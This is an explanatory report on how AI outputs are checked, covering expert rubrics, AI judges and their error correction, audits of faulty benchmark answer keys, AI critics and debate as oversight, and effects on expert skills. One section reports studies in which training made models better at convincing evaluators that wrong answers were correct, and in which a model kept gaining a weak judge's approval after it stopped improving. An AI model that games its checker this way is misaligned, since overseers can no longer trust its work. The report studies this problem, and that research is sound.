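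Suppose the clinic's physicians fail 10 of 40 answers and the judge catches only six of those 10. Its explanations show that it passed the other four because they gave the right number, even though they presented a two-year-old test as last week's. The physicians add the test date to the criterion, and the judge now catches nine. Because they fitted the rubric to those 40 answers, the guide recommends a final test on 15 to 20 new ones. That sample is very small. If five of 20 answers are bad, a judge that normally catches only 55% of bad answers will still catch all five about one time in 20.

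Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) used a similar process in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* for Hyperscribe, their company's software for turning recorded medical appointments into patient chart updates. Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for 823 cases. For each case, a clinician read the transcript, compared three to five notes from different versions of the software, picked the best and the worst, and wrote weighted criteria. An AI judge then scored both notes three times. The researchers accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest score. Only a little over half of the 5,797 rubrics passed.

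This test shows only that the judge can reproduce the author's ranking of two notes the author had already seen. When the researchers used two clinicians' accepted rubrics to rank ten other notes for the same case, the rankings were only moderately similar. For the first four versions of the software, the median Kendall's tau was 0.47 to 0.57, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The clinicians said that treatment plans, who had said what, and patients' emotions were the hardest to turn into criteria.

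### HealthBench

OpenAI used physician-written rubrics on a much larger scale in HealthBench, its 2025 test of health conversations. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the company built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different criteria. Physicians wrote the criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion a point value. In an example from the UK government's documentation for *HealthBench* about a patient starting insulin, the criterion "Explains indication for insulin therapy" is worth five points.

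GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each criterion. To test this, OpenAI had physicians make the same decisions, then compared GPT-4.1's agreement with the physicians to the physicians' agreement with one another. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 matched or beat the average physician on five of seven themes, ranked in the top half of physicians on six, and was never in the bottom third.

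*MeditronFO* (2026) repeated the test with another grader, Gemma-4-31B, on 29,511 decisions, each made by two to five physicians. The model scored 0.698 and the physicians 0.672 on macro F1, which gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria and has a maximum of 1. But Gemma-4-31B gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b a HealthBench score 6.9 points higher than OpenAI had reported, and 11.6 points higher on the hard questions. The gap between the graders varied with the type of criterion, so subtracting a fixed amount would not remove it. Two models' HealthBench scores are therefore comparable only if the same grader produced both.

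The physicians' decisions also cover only the "consensus" criteria, which apply to many conversations. Graders may be less accurate on the far more numerous criteria that physicians wrote for a single conversation.

*HealthBench Professional*, a 2026 successor to *HealthBench*, uses conversations that physicians wrote with ChatGPT for Clinicians. They cover advice on patient care, documentation and medical research. Three or more physicians write each rubric and revise it over three phases.

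### Can a model write the rubric?

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on 1,147 pairs of answers to requests about coding, science, safety and general topics. Annotators wrote a rubric for each request without seeing the answers. The judges then chose the better answer in each pair using no rubric, a rubric they had written themselves, or the annotators' rubric.

| Judge | No rubric | Judge's own rubric | Human rubric |
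|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |

Across the seven judges tested, human rubrics were 22 to 28 points better than the judges' own. The models tended to miss requirements that the user had not stated. One user asked how much 120,000 would earn in savings over 30 years but gave no interest rate. Under the human rubric, an answer earned credit for asking for the rate. The model's rubric covered the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3%.

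Five methods of generating rubrics recovered only 26 to 54% of the human criteria, and most of the criteria they produced did not match any human criterion. Gemini 3 Flash was correct about 57% of the time no matter how many rubrics it sampled, but 75% of the time when given just two randomly chosen human criteria.

The gap is probably smaller on ordinary work. Zhang and colleagues deliberately selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so judges without a rubric did little better than chance, or worse. Judges still made some errors with good rubrics. In one case, the judge marked an answer as failing an essential criterion but chose it anyway because its explanation was better.

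Shah and colleagues found a smaller gap for medical notes. They had OpenAI's o3 write one rubric per case and compared how its rubrics and the clinicians' rubrics ranked the notes. For the first four versions of Hyperscribe, the median tau between the model's rubric and a clinician's was 0.34 to 0.44, about 0.14 below the tau between two clinicians' rubrics. For the last three versions, it was 0.42 to 0.46, equal to or above the 0.38 to 0.43 between clinicians.

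They attribute this partly to higher scores overall, which leave less room for the notes' scores to differ, and partly to better model-written rubrics. The second explanation is doubtful because the model wrote only one rubric for each case, so the rubrics apparently stayed the same while the notes changed. A clinician's rubric costs about $29.50, compared with about $0.02 for the model's.

The two studies gave the models different amounts of information. For the medical notes, o3 had the transcript and the patient's chart, and its rubric only had to check whether the note recorded them faithfully. In RubricBench, the deciding requirement was often missing from the request. Earlier results fit this explanation, since model-written rubrics trained a medical model about as well as physicians' rubrics when the model writing them could see a reference answer.

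Physicians who review machine-written criteria usually approve them. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), two physicians largely agreed that the criteria were sound. A grader using those criteria gave scores that correlated with physicians' scores at 0.54, compared with 0.26 for a judge without a rubric, but the reported significance levels imply that these correlations are based on only about 50 cases. Approving criteria is also a weaker test than writing a rubric, because a physician can agree with every criterion without noticing that the most important one is missing.

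Existing expert rubrics can help a model write new ones. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared scores from model-written and human-written rubrics and found correlations of 0.33 to 0.55, with the highest when the model first looked up human rubrics for similar questions. A developer should avoid having the same model write and apply a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a controlled comparison in which this inflated the scores.

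### Criteria that change during grading

Experts may not know all their criteria until they have seen some outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine software practitioners build automatic checks for a model that extracted names from tweets. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but worked out many of those criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

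Some practitioners added a criterion when they saw a new kind of mistake, while others reinterpreted an existing one. Two of them began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those in which most of the items were proper nouns. This change may have corrected a rule that was too strict or lowered the standard to what the model could manage. One of the two also gave bad grades to some outputs they didn't believe were bad, only to be consistent with earlier grades.

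Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because a new model or prompt produces new kinds of output. The annotators for RubricBench, by contrast, wrote their criteria without seeing any answers, so that the answers wouldn't bias the criteria. A developer can combine the two by having experts draft the rubric from the task, revise it while grading a first batch, and then freeze it. The experts should then regrade that batch, since their earlier grades followed different rules, and test the judge on new outputs. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for reviewing clinical evidence, describes plans for a similar freeze. If several physicians review its criteria, they will work independently and settle their differences in writing before the freeze.

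### What happened in one development team

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-person university team that was building a chatbot to give instructors teaching advice. One of the researchers spent 12 weeks with the team. The developers drafted criteria from online guidance but found them too generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two teaching experts, who edited the criteria and compared the judge's scores with their own views of the chatbot's answers.

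The experts made the criteria more descriptive, but several had trouble remembering that they were assessing the criteria, not the chatbot. They also couldn't see how a change in wording affected the judge's scores, so they made mostly minor edits. One expert suggested editing the criteria live and watching the scores change.

The experts found grading the chatbot's answers so tedious that the developers took over, believing the workshops had taught them how experts would judge. They adjusted the judge's prompt until its rankings came closer to the experts' and their own, so the judge was partly matching what the developers thought the experts would say. The developers also considered dropping criteria on which most scores were perfect, because these didn't help them compare models. Dropping them is reasonable for a comparison, but it could remove a safety check that a later model would fail.

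Some experts worried about what would happen to their knowledge. One said of the system used to collect sample conversations, "I'm giving it all my tips and tricks". Szymanski and colleagues recommend telling experts exactly how a project will use their contributions and teaching them enough about the judge to question it. The study covered only one university team, which the experts trusted partly because it was not a business.

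### What a better rubric leaves unfixed

In *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues tested how much adding expert knowledge to a rubric helps judges of different sizes. The judges compared machine-written sentences about oil and gas drilling with reference sentences. One reference describes lowering equipment from 6,213 to 6,401 feet, while the machine's version gives 6,250 to 6,350 feet and names a different tool. The two sentences look much alike to a general reader, but they record different work.

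*LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text* compares judges given a simple request for a score with judges given a rubric of eight weighted criteria based on experts' annotations. Matching the main operation counted for half the score, and minor details for 6.25%. Large judges, with at least 70 billion parameters, agreed with experts much better when they had the rubric. Smaller judges misapplied the weights, and the rubric made their errors worse. According to the paper, they could not keep track of numbers and terminology even with the rubric.

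The rubric specified which differences matter in drilling, but it did not make the judges better at detecting them. Ordinary software can do some of the judges' work. Benzine and colleagues recommend having a program, not the judge, combine the criterion scores, and a program could also compare the depths.

### Checking a judge against another judge

Because expert labels are expensive, developers sometimes use a stronger model's verdicts instead. *Designing Efficient Verifiers for Legal Agents* (Trivedy, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2026), a study by the software company LangChain and the legal AI company Harvey, took this approach. An agent completed 40 legal tasks with a total of 2,348 criteria. The researchers treated Claude Opus 4.7's verdicts as correct and measured how closely cheaper judges matched them.

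Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 48.4% of the criteria that Opus failed, so it is probably too lenient for legal work. DeepSeek V4 Flash passed only 10.7%, and a revised prompt lowered this to 9.5%. These figures measure disagreement with Opus, and no lawyer labelled the criteria. If Opus wrongly passes a contract clause, a cheap judge that fails it is marked wrong, and tuning that judge to match Opus would teach it to pass the clause too.

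GPT-5.5 agreed with Opus on 95.7% of the criteria, which Trivedy and colleagues consider a reasonable upper limit for any judge. The two models disagreed on about 100 criteria, and since the only verdicts are pass and fail, exactly one model was wrong each time. Both could have been wrong on any number of the other 2,250 or so. The study therefore doesn't measure how good Opus is, though it does help a developer find a cheaper substitute. A lawyer could estimate both models' error rates by checking the 100 disagreements and a random sample of the agreements.

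### Estimating the true pass rate

Expert labels can also correct a judge's overall results. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that medical researchers developed for imperfect screening tests. Let θ be the true share of correct outputs, τ the judge's true acceptance rate, and r its true rejection rate, which is the share of wrong outputs it rejects. The judge passes some correct outputs and some wrong ones, so

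observed pass rate = θτ + (1 − θ)(1 − r).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed pass rate + r − 1) / (τ + r − 1).

Suppose a judge passes 80% of a model's outputs, with τ = 0.95 and r = 0.70. The true pass rate is then 0.50/0.65, or about 77%. The correction is small here because the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel. If the judge had passed 50% of the outputs, the true pass rate would be about 31%. Measured differences between models also shrink, so a true improvement of 10 points raises this judge's pass rate by only 6.5 points.

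The two rates must come from expert labels, since labels from another model would only measure how well the judge matches that model. They must also come from the same kind of task. Suppose the judge rejected 70% of wrong answers to easy questions (r = 0.70) but rejects only half of the wrong answers to hard ones. If it passes 80% of all answers to the hard questions, about 67% of them are actually correct, not the 77% that developers would calculate using r = 0.70. Lee and colleagues show that the proportion of correct outputs can differ between the labelled sample and the new data, provided that the judge passes correct outputs and rejects wrong ones at the same rates in both.

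A new generator can break this condition, as in the programming experiments described earlier, where the same tests accepted more of the stronger models' wrong programs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against using one set of rates for several models without specific justification.

The correction is only as precise as the two rates. If experts have labelled m₁ correct outputs and m₀ wrong ones, and the judge has graded a very large number of new outputs, the 95% margin of error is roughly

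1.96 × √(θ²τ(1 − τ)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²r(1 − r)/m₀) / (τ + r − 1).

The table applies this to the judge that passed 80%, with equal numbers of correct and wrong outputs in the labelled sample.

| Expert labels | Margin of error | Range for the true pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±12 points | 65–89% |
| 200 | ±6 points | 71–83% |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 74–80% |

With 50 labels, the top of Google's recommended range, a developer could not tell whether the model fails one time in three or one time in nine. The uncertainty is much greater if the judge is little better than chance, because τ + r − 1 is then close to zero.

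Experts could instead grade 200 randomly chosen outputs themselves. That would give a margin of about 5.8 points, so this judge and the correction formula save no expert time. If a judge's two rates are equal, both must be above about 85% before Lee and colleagues' method can be more precise than direct grading. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of human votes on chatbot answers, was good enough, though even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

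### How many expert labels a judge can save

A developer can get more from the same labels by using them to grade the model directly as well as to correct the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated the most that any such method can reduce the number of expert labels needed. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, unlimited verdicts from the judge reduce the number needed for a given precision to 1 − ρ² times what it would otherwise be. In the example above, ρ² is about 0.47. Used this way, 200 labels give the same precision as about 375 would alone, and the margin of error falls from 5.8 points to 4.3.

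Dorner and colleagues also proved the limit mentioned earlier, that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can at most halve the number of labels needed. For example, suppose the model and the judge each answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the judge marks the model wrong whenever their answers differ. Exactly one of them is right each time. Since they have the same total, each must be right in half of these cases, so half of the judge's rejections are mistakes. A less accurate judge would be mistaken more than half the time. For any judge that does better than chance, ρ² cannot be larger than the share of its rejections that are correct, so for a judge no more accurate than the model it cannot exceed one half, however many verdicts the judge gives.

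In the experiments, savings beyond this limit were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. But a judge with an expert's reference answer or a program to run may be more accurate at grading than the model is at answering, and the limit does not apply to such a judge.

### Screening judges without expert labels

Developers without expert labels can still rule out some bad judges. *EvidenceAgentBench* includes a check that gives the judge an empty answer, and the judge should mark every criterion "not met". If a criterion passes, either its wording or the judge is faulty. A similar check is to delete the critical recommendation from an answer, as researchers did in one of the medical training experiments.

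*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure with several steps and tries it on a chatbot that coaches dental hygiene students. Five judges scored answers from two small models on seven measures. The researchers first decided what a judge could reasonably score and left the rest to code. They then looked for missing, duplicated or constant scores, compared three judges that run on local computers with two commercial ones, and checked whether any judge favoured models from its own family. Finally, they tested whether the choice between the two models depended on which judge was used.

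The screening found problems that did not show in the average scores. Some answers from one model had been cut off, and one commercial judge reported invented content that no other judge found. The other model led in 29 of 35 comparisons, but the differences were too uncertain for the researchers to call it better on any of the seven measures.

Passing these checks is weak evidence that a judge is good. A local judge passed the comparison on a measure if the test found no clear difference from the agreement between the two commercial judges. A small sample makes such a difference harder to find. All five judges could also share a mistaken belief about gum disease. Claude wrote all the training examples and reference answers, and no dental hygienist had reviewed them. In the last stage of the procedure, experts grade the answers without seeing the judges' scores, but DeShong and colleagues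 have not yet carried out this stage.

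## How reliable are domain experts, and can AI help them check?

Domain experts make enough mistakes that developers should check expert-written answers before using them as a standard. In recent audits of difficult benchmarks, reviewers faulted between about 15% and 60% of the questions, though their definitions of a fault varied. Experts found many of these problems by re-examining official answers that differed from those of AI models. But models can also mislead experts, especially when a model gives a wrong verdict without evidence that the expert can check.

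### Errors in expert-written answer keys

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. According to its leaderboard page, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, nearly 1,000 people contributed questions, most of them professors, researchers and graduate degree holders. In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. Its agent Crow searched the scientific literature for evidence on the official answers, and independent experts also took part in the review.

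Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%. The other 20% depended on how one interpreted the question. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives a more exact figure. FutureHouse later released a set of 149 validated questions, fewer than half of those it had audited.

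One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in a particular year. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, each lasting about a thousandth of a second. A chemist could object that there was none on Earth for nearly all of that year, and that oganesson may not be a gas. The question writer evidently knew some chemistry, but wrote a trick question whose official answer fails on closer examination.

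The benchmark's reviewers did not have to verify a question's full explanation if this would take more than five minutes. A revised version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports the team's own checks. Experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer counts as disagreement, which is close to FutureHouse's result. The dissenting reviewer may be the one who is wrong, however.

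The makers had already paid members of the public to report errors, in a programme that ended in March 2025, and had removed the errors that people correctly flagged. FutureHouse's audit four months later found many that the programme had missed. The makers have since maintained a separate version, HLE-Rolling, which they revise using internal checks and feedback from outside experts. Its latest release, in September 2026, also replaced some easy questions with harder ones.

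The way the makers selected questions probably made the error rate much higher than the contributors' own. They considered a question only if leading models failed it, and a wrong official answer makes failure almost certain, because a model that answers correctly will not match it. Of more than 70,000 submissions, about 13,000 passed this test. If 5% of the submissions had wrong answers and all of these passed, they would make up about 3,500 of the 13,000, or 27%. The 5% is hypothetical, but it shows why the 29% is not a good estimate of how often chemists and biologists get things wrong in their ordinary work.

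### What later audits found

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba had outside experts judge every question in the benchmark, ran several models eight times on each one, and gave both sets of results to internal reviewers. They kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which has no effect on a model's score, so these counts don't mean that nearly three-quarters of the official answers were wrong. After the revisions, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 33% to 43% on the text-only questions, and from 14% to 52% on those where the question or the answer had changed.

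Some corrections are debatable. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. One question asked what share of the draft would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because graphics chips perform the two jobs differently and get slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which follows from the theory, but an engineer who had run the software could still defend the original answer.

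The most recent audit covers physics. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), faculty and graduate researchers re-examined questions in their own subfields. In HLE, they reviewed only the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, and they removed 86 as flawed, or 43% of all 202 physics questions. The true share could be higher, because they did not review flawed questions where the model's answer had matched the key.

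After the removals, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47% to 79%. This improvement came from removing questions, as the score went from the equivalent of 96 correct answers out of 202 to 91 out of 116. Removing questions that have no valid answer is right, but choosing them based on one model's failures may favour that model. Claude Fable 5 scored almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol before the audit and three points lower afterwards. The auditors also read the models' responses, and a persuasive response could have made some of them too ready to blame the question.

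The auditors repaired 29 of the 50 expert-written problems in CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, and excluded one. Many of the faults were missing assumptions. A specialist who writes a problem may leave out a boundary condition that seems obvious, and another specialist may then reach a different answer by sound reasoning.

Automatic graders also made many mistakes. On three benchmarks drawn from published exercises, only 4 of the 152 failures that auditors reviewed were errors by the model. Many of the rest came from graders that apply fixed rules. One of these graders gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the official answer was written in the equivalent form √6P/18.

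In all these audits, experts found the faults in other experts' work, often with a model's help. Checks by a question's author and a hurried reviewer are therefore weak, and a specialist who has enough time, a second opinion and a reason to doubt the answer is much more reliable.

### When approval rises faster than correctness

Checking becomes harder when a developer has trained a model to win the checker's approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested a standard form of such training, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The models answered questions about long passages or wrote short programs, and people judged whether the results were correct. Training made the models better at convincing people, but not better at the tasks. The share of incorrect results that people accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points for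 the questions and 18 for the programs.

The evaluators were paid readers and people who knew how to program. They had three to ten minutes per judgement, while the professionals in GDPval took an average of 109 minutes to review a piece of work. Specialists with more time might have caught many of the errors. The models were also small by today's standards. But the same problem can arise without human evaluators. In the later experiments at Scale AI, a model trained with a weak AI judge kept winning more approval from that judge after its answers had stopped improving.

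### What an AI critic adds

An AI critic reads an output and lists possible errors for a person to check. Deciding whether a reported error is real is usually easier than finding one. Suppose a document has ten errors, and a reviewer working alone would find four and miss six. If a critic lists six of the ten, independently of what the reviewer notices, it will include on average 3.6 of those the reviewer would have missed. If the reviewer confirms nine in ten of these, the total found rises from four to about seven. The gain shrinks if the critic overlooks the same errors as the reviewer. The critic will also list some errors that do not exist, and the reviewer may waste time on them or, worse, believe them.

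OpenAI tested this idea on code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). Contractors created training data for its critic model, CriticGPT, by inserting bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describing each one as if they had just found it. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to those of human contractors 63% of the time. The model caught more bugs than the contractors did, but it also reported more that didn't exist. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so their contribution was mainly to filter out false reports.

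A larger case came in 2026 from FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred difficult mathematics problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI had originally estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. In May, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check the flags. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) listed 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, about 42% of the benchmark. The original estimate had missed most of the faults, and few outside mathematicians could have noticed them because the problems are unpublished.

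A model's low confidence can also point to a bad question, even when the model doesn't identify the fault. When Zhai and colleagues repaired questions with defective wording, the models' stated confidence in their answers rose by between 2 and 11 points on average. Unusually low confidence could therefore help decide which questions an expert should reread first, though a shift this small would be a weak guide to any single question.

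### Help that misleads

How a model presents its help seems to matter as much as whether the help is right. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), people checked factual claims in AI-written answers with different kinds of AI assistance. The assistance made them more accurate overall, but they relied on it too much when it included the AI's verdict, confidence and explanation. They trusted it more appropriately when it included only search results and the relevant evidence. Using the AI's rating where it was confident and a person's where it was not brought a further benefit.

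The raters in that study were not specialists, but a trial with physicians found a similar danger. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases along with ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, while the others, who saw only correct recommendations, scored 85%. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to assess its output critically. The trial had no group without AI, so it measures the harm done by bad advice but cannot show whether the doctors would have done better with no advice.

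AI help has worked better for peer reviewers of scientific papers. *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial covering about 20,000 reviews at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. For each selected review, an AI system privately suggested where the reviewer could be clearer, more specific or more polite. About 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, and independent readers found the revised versions more informative. The system never told reviewers what to think of the paper, which left little room for the kind of error that misled the doctors. But the trial did not test whether reviewers found more mistakes in the papers.

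These experiments suggest giving experts something they can verify, such as a line of code, a cited passage or a counterexample. A verdict alone saves more time when it is right, but an expert who would have to start from scratch to check it will often accept it without checking.

### Debate before a less informed judge

Debate gives the checker both sides of the case, where a critic gives only one. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two models argue for opposing answers while a person, who may know much less than either, decides which is right. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge only has to recognise a flaw once it has been pointed out, rather than find it in a long argument. The method depends on falsehoods being harder to defend than to refute.

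Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters could read a story and the judges could not, though the judges could see which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without help. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

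In another arrangement, a single adviser argues to the judge for a right or a wrong answer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people played all the roles. Judges reached 84% accuracy after debates and 74% after hearing from one adviser. Comparing debate with a single adviser is more informative than comparing it with unaided judges, because almost any quotations from the story would help a judge who had not read it.

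Debate has helped less where the judge already has the relevant material. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who might argue for either side. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed on other tasks. Domain experts usually have the relevant material already. A physicist checking a derivation, for example, can see every line but needs help finding the error.

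Researchers have begun to use debate between AI models to supplement expert checking. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), physicists marked the first false step in AI-written solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 separately marked the same solutions, GPT-5.5 challenged its findings, and Claude replied. Claude then gave a final verdict after seeing GPT-5.5's own independent marking. An adjudicator combined the human and AI findings without knowing which were which. Of 154 solutions with correct final answers, 24 contained an error in the reasoning. The models provided a second set of findings alongside the physicists' own, but the study was not designed to test whether the exchange between the models improved the AI findings.

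Debate also cannot expose an error that both debaters believe, because neither has any reason to raise it.

### Who will do the checking?

People who work with AI agents disagree about what these results mean for experts. The software engineer Addy Osmani expects machines to do most of the checking. In *Agentic Verification* (2026), he argues that the bottleneck in programming has moved from writing code to knowing that it is correct, and that agents need better ways to check this themselves. One way is a test that goes through the program as a customer would, from signing up to paying. Another is a test that states a rule that must always hold, such as that an account balance never becomes negative, and generates thousands of inputs to try to break it. Under this approach, a person is still responsible for the finished product but reviews the evidence from these checks instead of reading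 every line. Each time the agent makes a mistake, the person turns the correction into a permanent test.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect human checking to remain the scarce resource. In their economic model, the cost of automating a task falls rapidly, while the cost of verifying the result falls slowly because it depends on people's time and experience. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens, and companies have an incentive to release unchecked work. According to MIT Sloan, this is already happening with code, because models write it faster than anyone can review it and companies often ship it anyway.

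Catalini and colleagues also think that the supply of experts will shrink. Beginners learn to recognise bad work by doing the routine tasks that companies automate first. Experienced people help to replace themselves by writing down what they know, which also worried some of the teaching experts who advised on the university chatbot. Osmani's permanent tests are an example of writing down what experts know, from the employer's side.

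In GDPval, reviewing an attempt took about 27% as long as doing the task. At that rate, an expert who has to review everything could approve at most about 3.7 times as much work as they could do alone, even if the AI system produced it instantly and never made a mistake.

Reviewing only the outputs a verifier rejects is safe if its false acceptance rate is low. The judge described earlier accepted 54 correct outputs and 20 wrong ones out of 100. An expert who reviewed only the 26 it rejected would save about three-quarters of the reading and recover six good outputs, but the 20 wrong ones would go out unseen. This approach works well with a proof checker, which accepts almost nothing false. With a lenient judge, the expert also needs to read a random sample of the accepted outputs, because the errors that matter most are the ones the judge accepted.

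If Osmani is right, people should spend less time on each accepted change without more faults turning up after release. This already fits some cases. DeepSeek stopped using human labellers in its last two rounds of training, and mathematicians accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without reading it. If Catalini and colleagues are right, unchecked work should grow, and experts who can check it should become more valuable. Two other cases fit that prediction better. Software maintainers would have merged only about half of the changes that passed their tests, and hundreds of OpenAI manuscripts are still waiting for readers. Both predictions can be right about different kinds of work, since DeepSeek's training and the proof have an exact or well-agreed standard, while the software changes and manuscripts do not.

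The evidence on beginners is more worrying. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used US payroll records and found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The comparison controls for company-wide shocks, but it cannot show that AI caused the decline, or that the young people who missed out on jobs would have become good checkers.

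Experienced people may lose skill as well. A study of four Polish endoscopy centres by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after the centres began using AI for other patients. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

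*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a randomised experiment at Anthropic, measured how much 52 programmers learned while completing tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one, and the largest difference was on questions about finding errors in code. The assistant did not make them significantly faster. Programmers who asked it to explain things learned much more than those who had it do all the work.
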